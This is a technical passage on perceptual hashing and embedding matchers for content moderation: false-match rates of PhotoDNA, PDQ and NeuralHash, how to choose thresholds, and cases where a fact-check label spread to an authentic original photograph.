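PDQ's engineers decided what it should ignore, whereas Apple's NeuralHash, announced in 2021 for finding abuse imagery in iCloud Photos, learned this from examples. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) describes training the network on pairs of pictures. The network learns to give similar numbers to an original and an edited version of it, and dissimilar numbers to two different pictures.

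NeuralHash then turns the network's numbers into 96 bits. The numbers for each picture can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and each bit records which side of a fixed dividing plane the arrow falls on. If two arrows point in nearly the same direction, few planes separate them. If the planes are placed at random, the chance that any one of them separates two arrows is the angle between the arrows divided by 180 degrees. Arrows 15 degrees apart would therefore differ in 8 of the 96 bits on average, and arrows at right angles in 48.

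Apple's plan counted two images as a match only if their hashes were identical. If the planes were random and independent, two arrows one degree apart would agree on all 96 bits about 59% of the time, and two arrows five degrees apart about 7% of the time. So for an edited copy to match, the network has to give it almost exactly the same numbers as the original. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that many edited copies get a different hash.

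They also found the opposite error, in which unrelated pictures matched. With an ideal 96-bit hash, a collision between two unrelated pictures becomes likely only after about 280 trillion pictures, but they found several among only about 65,000 photographs of faces. This is probably because portraits resemble one another in the features the network learned to use, so their hashes fall within a small part of the available range. A matcher that works well on a varied set of holiday pictures may therefore work badly on a platform full of selfies. Apple reproduced the results. It had already dropped the iCloud plan after criticism over privacy and security, though NeuralHash is still on its devices.

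### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

An embedding usually keeps the network's numbers instead of reducing them to bits. Software then uses *nearest-neighbour search* to find the bank entries whose numbers are closest to those of a new upload. This may match a picture to a tightly cropped copy or to a photograph of the same scene from another angle, both of which PDQ would miss.

This tolerance is also the weakness, because a model trained to recognise subjects will place two pictures of flooded motorways close together even if they show different countries and only one has a shark in it. A verdict about one particular photograph will not be reliable when copied to such a match. A verdict about a subject, such as "this shows a handgun", may still be correct, although the software is then classifying new pictures more than finding copies.

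Nearest-neighbour search also returns a nearest neighbour for every upload, even one unrelated to anything in the bank. The system therefore needs a threshold for how similar two pictures must be before it copies a verdict. Without one, a photo of someone's lunch would inherit the verdict on whichever banked picture was closest to it.

Embeddings take more space to store and more computation to search than hashes. A PDQ hash takes 32 bytes, while an embedding of 512 numbers at four bytes each takes 2,048. A bank of 10 million items therefore takes 320 megabytes as hashes and about 20 gigabytes as embeddings. *Goals and non-goals*, a design document for Meta's open-source matching tool, sets a target of holding 10 million PDQ hashes in under 8 gigabytes of memory on one machine. It leaves embeddings to platforms that need more than about 1,000 lookups a second and can employ large teams.

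At 1,000 uploads a second, checking every entry in a bank of 10 million would take 10 billion comparisons a second. Operators therefore sort the entries into groups and search only the groups nearest to the new item. This shortcut can miss a copy that a full search would find, because the closest entry is sometimes in a group that wasn't searched.

Replacing the model also changes which items match, so a verdict that caused no trouble for years could start to produce false matches. The operator should therefore repeat the accuracy tests after every update. The operator also has to process every banked item again, because numbers from two different models aren't comparable. This is impossible if the bank holds only the numbers and not the original items.

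### Matching claims in text

Fact-checkers often meet the same false claim in different words. Matching identical text finds copied-and-pasted chain messages, especially if it ignores capitalization and punctuation, but it misses any rewording. Counting shared words can also catch some rewordings, but it makes errors of its own.

Suppose a fact-checker has rated "The dam has failed" false. Treat each sentence as a list of word counts and compare the lists by *cosine similarity*, which here runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical counts. Each word in these sentences appears only once, so the score is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two sentence lengths:

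| New sentence | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "The dam has not failed" | 4 ÷ √(4 × 5) | 0.89 |
| "The reservoir wall collapsed" | 1 ÷ √(4 × 4) | 0.25 |

The denial scores far higher than the paraphrase, so any threshold low enough to include the paraphrase would also include the denial and label a true statement "false".

A sentence embedding usually places paraphrases close together, because the model has learned that terms like "dam" and "reservoir wall" appear in similar contexts. But a claim and its denial also appear in similar contexts, often in the same news article, and differ by one short word, so many models place them close together too.

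This is useful for a search engine, because someone who types "dam has failed" wants to find the article headed "No, the dam has not failed". But software that copies verdicts must keep the two apart, because their verdicts are opposite. Other small changes can cause the same problem. "The flood killed 50 people" may be rated as similar to "The flood killed 500 people", and "Officials deny that the dam has failed" may be rated as similar to the rumour itself.

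A safer system works in two stages. First, software splits a post into separate claims and retrieves perhaps ten similar claims from the archive. Splitting helps because a single embedding of a long post mostly captures its general topic. Then a person, or a second model that reads the new and archived claims together, decides whether the post asserts each archived claim, denies it or says something else. This check is slower, but it covers ten candidates instead of the whole archive. The archive should store the full claim with its verdict, because a checker who sees only "false" can't tell what was false.

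### Comparing the matchers

When a user disputes a match, somebody has to explain it, which is easiest with cryptographic hashes and PDQ. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* shows a picture after each stage of a PDQ-style calculation, and an operator could do the same for two disputed pictures. With a neural network, the reviewer can compare the items but usually can't tell which features produced the score. *Perceptual hashing technology*, a report by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, says outsiders may also find it hard to scrutinise the hash banks themselves. In the table, "tolerance" means the changes that usually leave a match intact.

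| Matcher | Tolerance | Typical false match | Can a person see why two items matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | None | The same file, posted for a different purpose | Yes, the files are identical |
| PDQ | New file format, smaller size, a few added words | One meme template with two different messages | Mostly, by viewing the shrunken grey versions |
| PhotoDNA | New file format, smaller size, minor edits | Probably pictures with edges in similar places | Only partly, because the algorithm is secret |
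| NeuralHash | Some of the edits it learned to ignore | Portraits of two different people | Rarely |
| Image embedding | Heavy cropping, sometimes a new camera angle | Two separate events of the same kind | Sometimes the shared subject is obvious, but the score is not |
| Text embedding | Rewording | A claim and its denial | The shared topic is clear, but the score is not |

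## Setting the match threshold and estimating false matches

All of these matchers except cryptographic hashes need a threshold. Loosening it finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

### Missed copies against false matches

In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) measured both errors on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. Steinebach first compared each photograph with altered copies of itself, then compared all 2,000 with one another. To make the cropped copies below, Steinebach removed nine rows and nine columns of pixels from pictures whose longer side was 400 pixels.

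| Largest distance that counts as a match | Heavily compressed copies found | Slightly cropped copies found | Photographs with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 97.2% | 1.0% | None |
| 150 | 98.7% | 16.5% | None |
| 175 | 99.6% | 56.0% | None |
| 200 | 99.8% | 85.5% | None |
| 225 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.6% |

If users mostly re-save files, an operator can set a strict threshold and miss few copies. If users often crop them, the operator would need a threshold of about 225 to find nearly all the cropped copies, and the test had already produced false matches by that level. Steinebach considered 150 to 175 a good compromise, but warned that a real service makes far more comparisons than the test involved and might need a stricter threshold.

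PDQ involves the same trade-off. McKeown and Buchanan compared 50 million random pairs of Flickr photographs, whose PDQ hashes differed by 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. Heavy compression changed a picture's hash by 2 bits on average, a small watermark by 26, and trimming 5% from every edge by 83. A limit of 30 bits therefore finds nearly all the compressed copies, more than half of the watermarked ones and hardly any of the trimmed ones.

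Finding even half of the trimmed copies would require raising the limit to 84 bits. If the distances between unrelated pictures followed a bell curve, roughly one random pair in 20 million would be that close. With a bank of a million items, about one upload in 20 would then produce a false match.

A bell curve doesn't predict the closest pairs well, though. Under a bell curve, fewer than one pair in 10³¹ would differ by 30 bits or less, yet the closest pair in the sample differed by only 10. Those two may have been almost the same photograph, since McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates. But real uploads also contain many photo series, templates and repeated backgrounds, so an operator has to count the close pairs in real data instead of calculating their number from the curve.

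### How the number of false matches grows

The expected number of false matches is approximately

**p × B × U**

where *p* is the per-comparison rate, *B* is the number of items in the bank and *U* is the number of new uploads.

The hypothetical platform in the opening section wrongly matched one upload in a million. Its bank held 10,000 items, so its false match rate per comparison was one in 10 billion. If the bank grew to a million items and the matcher stayed the same, one upload in 10,000 would match falsely. A billion uploads would then produce 100,000 false matches instead of 1,000.

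If the bank and the uploads both double, false matches quadruple. A platform that joins an industry hash-sharing scheme may add millions of entries to its bank in a day. A threshold that worked well for the platform's own small bank could then produce more false matches than its reviewers can handle.

Multiplying *p* by *B* gives the per-item rate only when the result is well below 1, because an upload that matches three entries still counts as one upload. The formula for the expected number of matching pairs holds even if the comparisons are not independent.

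### Unaltered faces that matched

The best public evidence on natural false matches is a study that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They hashed 202,599 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, and the same number of photographs without people. They also blurred the portraits to different degrees, partly because people who share abuse imagery may blur faces to hide who they are.

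For NeuralHash, only identical hashes counted as matches. Some of the portraits were copies or near-copies of others, and the last column gives the share of these that the algorithm failed to match.

| Pictures | False matches | Hashes computed before the first one | Similar pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | – | – |
| Portraits | 12 | About 70,000 | 64.7% |
| Portraits with only the face blurred | 6 | About 70,000 | 77.3% |
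| Portraits with medium blur | 126 | About 6,200 | 57.9% |
| Portraits with heavy blur | 270 | About 3,100 | 47.3% |

The first false match among ordinary portraits came after about 2¹⁶ hashes, instead of the 2⁴⁸ expected of an ideal hash.

Part of the explanation is that the bits are unbalanced. In an ideal hash, each bit is 1 for half of all pictures. In a sample of 30,000 portraits, 30 of the 96 bits were set to 1 in fewer than 35% or more than 65% of the pictures. No bits were this unbalanced for pictures without people. But this imbalance alone would reduce the expected number of hashes only to 2^43.5, or about 12 trillion.

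The bits also depend on one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent bits. In the same way, asking for a person's age and year of birth adds little if a form already asks for their date of birth. In the portrait hashes, about 14% of the pairs of bits agreed clearly more or less often than expected by chance, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people.

Microsoft has not disclosed PhotoDNA's match threshold. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used Euclidean distance and tested thresholds of 150 and 175, the two ends of Steinebach's recommended range. At 150, they found one false pair among the unblurred portraits and missed 24.1% of the similar pictures. At 175, they found 32 false pairs and missed 17.8%. The closest false pair was at a distance of 144.

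This is consistent with Steinebach, who saw no false match below 200. Steinebach's largest test compared 600 pictures with about 160,000 others, which makes about 96 million comparisons. At the rate found for portraits at 175, a test of that size would produce 0.16 false matches on average, so it would usually find none.

The two studies' figures for missed copies also measure different things. Steinebach made the copies by editing files. The similar pictures in CelebA include some portraits in nearly the same pose, which may be separate photographs from the same occasion, so PhotoDNA will probably miss less than 24.1% of ordinary re-saved copies.

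Testing on portraits may also overestimate the rate of false matches. CelebA consists mostly of celebrities facing the camera, and more than 70% of the pictures show white people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to real abuse imagery and accept that error rates on it might be somewhat lower. NeuralHash produced 12 false matches among faces and none among pictures without people, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for PhotoDNA at 150 was one against none, which could easily be due to chance.

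Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results, and the researchers confirmed that their PhotoDNA results, which came from leaked code, are accurate for the version now in use.

### From one false pair to a billion uploads

After setting aside the known duplicates, the researchers had 197,970 portraits. These form 197,970 × 197,969 ÷ 2, or about 1.96 × 10¹⁰, different pairs. One false pair among them is a per-comparison rate of about 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Suppose a platform has a bank of one million portraits and receives a billion more as uploads:

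| | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| False pairs in the study | 1 | 32 |
| Per-comparison rate | 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Per-item rate | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 610 |
| Expected false matches | 51,000 | 1.6 million |
| 95% interval for that number | 1,300 to 284,000 | 1.1 to 2.3 million |

The interval at 150 is wide because it is based on a single false pair, which is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6. The real uncertainty is even greater because the pairs overlap. Each portrait appears in almost 198,000 of them, so one unusual picture could cause several false matches.

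The estimates also assume that everything in the bank and every upload is a portrait like those in CelebA. If only a tenth of the bank and a tenth of the uploads were such portraits, 1% of comparisons would be between two portraits, and these would produce about 510 false matches at threshold 150. Comparisons involving other pictures would add an unknown number.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel express the same rates as an *effective length*, the length of an ideal hash that would produce as many false matches. Two unrelated pictures share an ideal *n*-bit hash with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. A rate of 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ is 1 in 2^34.2, so on portraits PhotoDNA at threshold 150 has an effective length of 34.2 bits, although its hashes are 1,152 bits long. At threshold 175, its effective length is 29.2 bits. NeuralHash has an effective length of 30.7 bits on the same portraits and 26.0 bits on heavily blurred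 ones.

They used these lengths to predict false matches in larger collections. The predictions fitted the data well where there were enough false matches to compare, as with NeuralHash on blurred portraits and PhotoDNA at a threshold of 175. At a threshold of 150, there was only one false match, which was too few to check the method.

The percentages they published from this method are shares of images that match *another image in the same set*, so they rise as the set grows. For PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150, they estimate a false-positive rate of 0.005% for a million images and 0.51% for 100 million. A platform usually compares uploads with a bank, and its false-positive rate per upload depends on the size of that bank. If it compares 100 million portraits with a bank of one million, it should expect false matches on about 0.005% of them, or 5,100. Using the 0.51% rate would give an estimate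 of 510,000, which is 100 times too high.

If 500,000 of the billion uploads are true copies and the study's miss rates apply to them, loosening the threshold from 150 to 175 would find 31,500 more copies but add almost 1.6 million false matches, about 50 for each extra copy. The share of all matches that are false would rise from around 12% to around 80%.

### One in 50 billion of what?

The European Commission told the European Parliament in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace the number to Hany Farid's 2019 testimony to the US Congress, in which he did not explain how he arrived at it.

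In 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set the same number as a goal, requiring that any tool misclassify an image no more than once in 50 billion. The interviewer in SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) also called this a requirement, along with a limit of two milliseconds per image. Later tests may have confirmed that PhotoDNA met the goal, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel knew of no independent and rigorous evaluation that had.

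The 2008 requirement applies to each *image*, while the Commission's sentence does not specify a unit. The difference is enormous:

- **Per comparison**, 1 in 50 billion is 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The rate for portraits at threshold 150 is about 2.5 times as high, and its 95% interval includes the official figure. At 175, the rate is about 80 times as high.
- **Per image**, with a bank of a million portraits, the rate at 150 is 1 in 19,600, about 2.5 million times the official figure. To meet the requirement, the matcher would need a per-comparison rate of 1 in 5 × 10¹⁶.

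Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA fails the requirement by many orders of magnitude. That is right for portraits and a large bank if the requirement is taken literally, but the size of the gap depends on how large the collection is. If the Commission was referring to comparisons, the single false pair at 150 is too little evidence to refute it.

Other published figures have the same problem. ICMEC's *PhotoDNA*, a document from the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, gives the likelihood of a false positive as 1 in 10 billion. Steinebach mentions an NCMEC study that claimed less than 1 in a trillion, and suspects that the figure mixes test results with mathematical assumptions. Here is what each would mean for a bank of one million and a billion uploads:

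| Published rate | False matches if the rate is per comparison | False matches if the rate is per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 50 billion | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be less than one in a trillion per year. Its measured false match rate was 3 in 100 million images, so it relied on flagging an account only after about 30 matches, according to Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*.

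Some child-protection groups think critics exaggerate the risk of false matches. After academics warned in an open letter that scanning private messages would produce millions of errors a day, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* said that people had made the same argument against PhotoDNA, and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

The lack of a scandal is reasonable evidence that PhotoDNA, together with its reviewers and appeals, has not wrongly exposed huge numbers of people. Meta still reported a false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024. But the lack of a scandal is weak evidence about the matcher itself, because the public never hears of false matches that reviewers dismiss before anything happens to the user. Companies may also use stricter thresholds than 150, and most of what people upload is not a close-up of a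 face.

### Testing thresholds on pictures that should not match

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tests 35 fingerprinting methods for a different purpose, recovering lost records of a file's origin. Some publishers attach a signed record of origin to their files, but platforms often remove it. A registry can recover the record by matching the file's fingerprint, and a false match attaches one file's history to another. The researchers work for a company that develops provenance software, but the company made none of the methods they tested.

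For images, the researchers built a registry of 98,985 product photographs from online shops. They then took photographs of products that were not in the registry and edited each one in 35 ways. Any match was therefore an error. They used half of the photographs to set a threshold for each method and the other half to test it.

Thresholds set to produce false matches on 1% of the unregistered pictures gave actual rates between 0.2% and 1.3% on the second half. For video, the same procedure gave 3.2% to 6.8%. The video thresholds were based on 500 test items, made up of 25 versions each of 20 clips from a few films. Versions of one clip tend to match or fail together, so the test was effectively much smaller than 500 independent items.

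The size of a test also limits how strict a threshold it can justify. Kazempourradi and colleagues reported a per-comparison rate only if they would expect at least five false matches in their data at that rate. The image test made about 2.7 billion comparisons, enough for a rate of 1 in 100 million but not for 1 in a billion. A registry of ten million items would need the stricter rate to be sure of keeping false matches below 1% of new pictures, so the test was too small to set a threshold for a registry of that size.

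Some hashing methods cannot reach very low false-match rates at any threshold. The strictest threshold is a distance of zero, which accepts only identical hashes. For two types of 64-bit hash, different pictures shared a hash more often than once in 100 million comparisons, so no threshold could achieve that rate. Even at the easier rate of 1 in 10 million, Blockhash had no usable threshold, while PDQ found 49.5% of the edited copies. The edits included severe ones, such as crops that removed most of the picture.

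Most false matches were between near-copies of one design, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones. Even the worst method matched different photographs of the same product only 0.7% of the time, and the perceptual hashes almost never did. When the researchers left all the near-copies in the data and counted them as errors, they had to make the thresholds much stricter. At the 1% target, the share of edited copies that PDQ found fell from 49.5% to 21.4%, and no method found more than 24%.

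An operator should decide which near-copies count as false matches before measuring how often they occur, because this depends on the ruling. A ruling that a phone case infringes an artist's copyright probably applies to every phone case with that artwork, but a ruling that it catches fire may apply to only one model.

A second check may not help with near-copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried accepting a match only when enough small details lined up between the two pictures. A fixed requirement of 12 matching details cut PDQ's false matches from 267 to 134 and lowered the detection rate by 1.4 percentage points. But when they compared methods at the same limit on false matches, the extra check did not find more copies. Many of the remaining false matches were near-copies of one design, so their details lined up too.

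### Choosing a threshold on one's own data

A threshold from another study is a starting point, because the number of false matches depends on what a platform's users upload and what its bank contains. An operator can choose its own threshold as follows.

1. **Set a limit on false matches.** Suppose reviewers can deal with 200 a day and users upload 10 million items a day. The largest acceptable per-item rate is 1 in 50,000. With a bank of a million items, that is 1 in 50 billion per comparison.
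2. **Decide what counts as a false match.** For each kind of verdict, write down which near-duplicates should share it, so that people who judge the test matches apply the same rule.
3. **Collect ordinary uploads.** Draw them at random from recent traffic and compare them with the real bank at the loosest threshold under consideration. People then judge only the pairs that match, which makes a large sample affordable. Count several versions of one picture as one upload.
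4. **Collect true copies.** Use re-uploads that users or moderators have found, and make others with the edits that are common on the platform. If the only copies in the test are ones the matcher already found, the operator will underestimate how many it misses.
5. **Compare the thresholds.** For each one, record the false matches and the missed copies. Use the upper end of the plausible range for false matches, because a small count may be luck.
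6. **Check the choice on new data.** Test the chosen threshold on a second sample that played no part in the choice. Look separately at faces, screenshots, memes and other common types, since a good average can hide one type that matches constantly.

If a sample contains no false matches, a simple rule gives an upper limit: divide 3 by the number of uploads. The true rate is below the result with about 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 50,000, the operator therefore needs at least 150,000 uploads without a single false match. Here are invented results for PDQ from a sample of 300,000:

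| Largest distance that counts as a match | False matches in the sample | Upper limit per day | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 0 | 100 | 24% |
| 26 bits | 1 | 158 | 17% |
| 30 bits | 4 | 305 | 14% |
| 40 bits | 25 | 1,164 | 9% |

With a limit of 200 false matches a day, the operator should choose 26 bits. At 30 bits, the sample's four false matches scale up to about 133 a day, but the true number could plausibly be as high as 305. If missing 17% of copies at 26 bits is too many, the operator could check a larger sample, which might show that 30 bits stays within the limit. If it doesn't, the operator needs more reviewers or a better matcher.

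The operator also has to choose the threshold again as the bank grows. If the bank doubles to two million similar items, the upper bound on false matches at 26 bits rises from 158 to 316 a day, which exceeds the operator's limit.

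## Keeping a verdict on a fake off the authentic original

A forger who wants a convincing picture of a real event usually starts with a real photograph and changes only part of it. Apart from copies of the fake, the original is then the picture most similar to it. The original is probably also circulating widely, because forgers like pictures that people already recognise. When a fact-checker marks the fake "altered" and software copies that label to similar pictures, the original is therefore the authentic picture most likely to be mislabelled.

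False-match rates on random pairs don't measure this problem. A matcher that wrongly matches only one unrelated pair in a billion may still match most fakes to the photographs they were made from.

### The photograph of Donald Trump

On 13 July 2024 a gunman fired at Donald Trump during a rally in Pennsylvania. Evan Vucci of the Associated Press photographed Trump with a raised fist as Secret Service agents led him offstage. By the next day, people were sharing an altered version in which the agents were smiling. "Why are the secret service smiling? STAGED," one of them wrote on Threads. In the PolitiFact fact-check *Image that appears to show Secret Service agents smiling while escorting Trump*, Tuquero (2024) identified Vucci's photograph as the source. The agents weren't smiling in it or in Vucci's other pictures of the moment.

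Meta put a fact-check label on the doctored picture. Its software then searched for identical or nearly identical content, found the real photograph and labelled that too. Kaplan, Meta's vice-president for global policy, described the two pictures as "only subtly (although importantly) different", said that staff had worked quickly to correct the mistake, and denied that bias was the cause. The denial is plausible, since a matcher that ignores small changes would make the same mistake with any politician's photograph. Kaplan did not say how many posts of the real photograph got the label, or for how long.

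The fact-checker correctly judged a doctored picture to be doctored, and the matcher correctly found two pictures that were "alike enough", the test that *Do You See What I See?* (2022) gives for perceptual hashing.

Which differences matter depends on the verdict. The smiles were the only reason for the verdict "altered", but they would not have mattered for the verdict "this shows Trump after the shooting", which would have fitted both pictures. As far as Kaplan's account shows, Meta's system stored the picture and the label but not which difference made the label true.

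### Why a stricter threshold is not enough

Kaplan did not name the matcher, but PDQ illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the photograph is 2,000 pixels wide and 1,333 high, and the forger repaints three mouths, each about 40 pixels by 20. Each cell of PDQ's 64 × 64 grid covers about 31 pixels by 21. The forgery therefore affects only about a dozen of the 4,096 cells and would probably change the hash by a few bits at most.

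Innocent edits can change it much more. With McKeown and Buchanan's averages for heavy compression and a small watermark, and an assumed change of 4 bits for the smiles, the distances would look like this:

| Upload | Bits that differ from the banked fake | Should it get the label? |
|---|---|---|
| The fake, heavily compressed | 2 | Yes |
| The original | 4 | No |
| The fake with a small watermark | 26 | Yes |

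Any limit loose enough to catch the watermarked fake also catches the original. A limit of 2 bits would exclude the original, but it would also miss the watermarked fake and some of the compressed copies. If the smiles were too small to change any bits, no limit could separate the fake from the original.

Other perceptual hashes have the same weakness. *MONET* (2026), which describes removing duplicates from a large image collection, reports that small overlays hardly affect pHash, PDQ's forerunner.

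An operator can at least avoid using one matching threshold for every entry. *Stop the [Image] Steal* (2022) tracked images that people shared on Twitter to support false claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. For the forty most-shared images, the researchers loosened the matching from identical hashes to hashes that differed by up to 14 bits. This added an average of 15.5 shares each for thirty-nine of the images, or about 600 in all. The remaining image, a screenshot of a tweet, gained 1,604 shares, and its new matches included screenshots of different tweets.

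One entry therefore produced almost three-quarters of the extra matches. A loose threshold did little harm for most images, but it was useless for a picture whose meaning depended on a few lines of text. Doctored photographs need strict matching for a similar reason. A wholly AI-generated scene, such as the video of a ruined Haifa, has no original to protect, so an operator can usually match it more loosely.

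### The video with an extra song

Meta's matching can also be too strict, as the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* shows. In March 2025, former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte arrived in the Netherlands under arrest to face charges of crimes against humanity at the International Criminal Court. Facebook users then spread footage of a protest in Serbia as if it showed his supporters in the Netherlands. People in the footage were holding the Serbian flag, but somebody had added the text "Netherland" and audio of a crowd chanting "Duterte!"

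Three Philippine fact-checking organisations rated several versions false. Another version, with about 100,000 views, also had the patriotic song "Bayan Ko" in the background. None of the false ratings was applied to it. Meta put it in the fact-checkers' queue, but they had too many posts to review and never got to it. Posts drop out of that queue after seven days. Meta temporarily showed the post lower in some users' feeds because its software predicted that the post contained misinformation.

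Meta told the Board that the fact-checker specifies whether the falsehood is in the caption, in all or part of the video or audio, or in the combination of media and caption. Software then copies the rating only to posts that match in that respect. A rating of the video alone spreads to the same video under any caption, while a rating of the video and caption together spreads only to posts where both match. Small variations in formatting or overlaid text are acceptable if the post still conveys "the same debunked claim".

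Meta decided that the version with the song fell outside these limits, since some of the rated videos had different audio or captions. It defended strict matching by arguing that a small change in a claim's wording can make it true or false. The Oversight Board agreed, but considered the song a minor variation because the footage and chanting still conveyed the same false claim. The Board also accepted that software might be unable to make that judgement at scale. Software that ignored the soundtrack could label a copy in which somebody explains that the video is fake.

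Changing the threshold doesn't help the software distinguish changes that affect the verdict from those that don't. A tiny change to the pixels made the verdict wrong for the Trump photograph, but the verdict on the Serbian footage still held after an obvious change to the soundtrack. A stricter threshold might have prevented the error with the photograph, but the software would have missed even more versions of the video. A looser one would have had the opposite effect.

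### Storing the altered part with the verdict

Meta's fact-checkers already record roughly where the falsehood is. For a doctored photograph the record needs to be more precise, because "the image is false" doesn't distinguish the smiling agents from the real ones. An operator could add a second check:

1. When a fact-checker has found the original, software lines it up with the fake and marks where they differ. The fact-checker confirms which difference justifies the verdict, since the two files may also differ in colour or cropping.
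2. The operator stores that region from both pictures with the verdict.
3. When an upload matches the fake, software lines it up with the banked picture and cuts out the same region.
4. Software compares the cut-out with both stored versions. If it is clearly closer to the fake's, the upload gets the label. If it is clearly closer to the original's, it doesn't. If neither is clear, a person decides.

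The last step compares a picture's distances to the two versions instead of testing one distance against a fixed limit. Heavy compression blurs a smiling mouth, but the compressed picture should still look more like the smiling version than the serious one. The method fails when the picture is too small for anyone to see the mouth, or when a sticker covers it.

For a video, the stored part can combine pictures and sound. The entry for the Serbian footage would match only copies that have both the pictures and the chanting, and the software would ignore the song. The software should send any copy with added speech to a person, because the speaker may be debunking the video.

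So far this method rests more on reasoning than on evidence. The whole-picture check that Kazempourradi and colleagues tried would accept both a fake and its original, because the two share nearly all their details. A check of only the altered region should do better, but an operator would have to test that.

Fact-check articles are a good source of test material because they often identify the original. An operator could collect 200 pairs of fakes and originals, re-save and resize both pictures in each pair, and count how many originals get a label and how many fakes don't. If no originals got a label, the true rate of wrongly labeled originals for such pairs would be below 1.5% with about 95% confidence.

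### Banking the original as acceptable

A fact-checker who has found the original can also add it to an ignore list on the day the fake enters the bank, without waiting for a photographer to complain. PolitiFact's article named Vucci's photograph two days after the shooting, so the information was available early in that case.

But a simple ignore list containing the original would also match the fake, because the two are so similar. If they are 4 bits apart and the ignore list accepts anything within 30 bits, every close copy of the fake will match both the ignore list and the bank. Giving the ignore list priority would then remove the label from the fake too, while giving the bank priority would leave the wrong label on the original.

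The software should choose whichever entry is closer. If both are close, it should use the altered region to decide. Alternatively, the operator can list the original by its cryptographic hash. The hash can't exempt the fake, but it leaves re-saved copies of the original unprotected.

A signed record of origin can also identify an authentic file. Young and colleagues, in a study for Microsoft comparing ways to authenticate media, describe how this works under C2PA, an open standard. The camera, editing program or publisher attaches information about the file's history and signs it cryptographically. The record includes a hash of the file, which software can recompute to detect any change made since signing. A platform could withhold an "altered" label from a file with a valid record signed by a news agency, if it keeps a reliable list of trusted signers. The record proves only who signed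 the file and what they declared about it, not that the picture is truthful. This method also can't identify the many copies that have lost their records.

### What Microsoft's study recommends for fingerprint matches

Young and colleagues also listed 60 combinations of results that software could get by checking a file's signed record, invisible watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one its publisher had signed. In all 20, the file matched the hash in either a valid attached record or a stored record found through a watermark. When a fingerprint match was the only evidence, confidence was at the lowest level.

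They concluded that fingerprinting is "not a viable path to high-confidence validation" but is still valuable for people who examine important cases by hand. They recommended that public tools normally show only high-confidence results and that companies give investigators access to the weaker signals.

The 60 combinations come from an analysis of what could happen, so they don't show how often it does. The study is about tracing a file's origin, while a fact-check can properly apply to many files with different histories. But its reasoning fits the Trump photograph, because a fingerprint match could show that the two pictures looked alike but not that both were doctored.

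Young and colleagues want verification sites to show where someone edited a picture, with a thumbnail of the earlier version if possible. This advice is useful for reviewers too. In one of their scenarios, somebody uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph. An "AI-modified" label alone would make the whole picture seem fake, but the thumbnail and the marked region let viewers see how little has changed.

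A reviewer who checks matches needs the same view, with the upload, the fake and the original side by side and the altered region outlined. Without it, someone working quickly could easily miss a changed expression. Young and colleagues warn that thumbnails take more storage than hashes. For fact-checks the extra storage is small, since 150,000 entries with two 10-kilobyte thumbnails each would take about 3 gigabytes.

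The Oversight Board recommended adding a separate queue to the tool that fact-checkers use, for content that is similar but not nearly identical to something they have already checked in the same country. A fact-checker who knows the Serbian footage could recognise the version with the song within seconds. But reviewers' time is scarce, and during a crisis the queue would still grow faster than they could clear it, so the operator would have to put the most widely seen posts first.

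### A label that is true of both pictures

An operator can also reduce the harm of a false match by writing a label that is true of both the fake and the original. "Altered photo" is false on the original, but "An edited version of this photo shows the agents smiling. In the original they were not" works on either picture, and readers can look at the faces to see which one they have.

Twitter, now X, took a step in this direction in 2023. When a volunteer's note spread to other posts with the same image, it appeared with the words "This note is about the image", according to IBTimes UK's *Twitter tests Community Notes for images, videos as company value tumbles*. This label explains why a note may not address a post's text, but it doesn't warn readers that the post's image may differ from the one the note was written about.

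Better wording helps only people who read it, and many will see a warning and scroll past. An operator would also need to test whether readers understand it. On Facebook, an "altered" rating can also reduce a post's reach, so the real photograph could lose readers even if its label is accurate.

### How fact-checks and notes spread in 2026

Meta has replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, which volunteers write. Elsewhere, it still copies fact-checkers' ratings to similar content under the rules it described to the Oversight Board. It is also testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, but fact-checking will continue there until Meta is satisfied that notes work.

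Meta copies a note to matching posts only within the same app, and only after contributors have voted to copy it. Its rules don't specify whether the voters see each matching post first. If the voters don't, they could approve a note for "nearly identical" copies of a doctored photograph without realising that one of those is the original. The author of a post can ask for another review, but the note stays up in the meantime.

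X links each rating of a note about an image or video to the post where the rater saw the note, so a run of poor ratings on one post can reveal a bad match. When an AI system writes the note, raters must first agree that it would be helpful on every post with that media.

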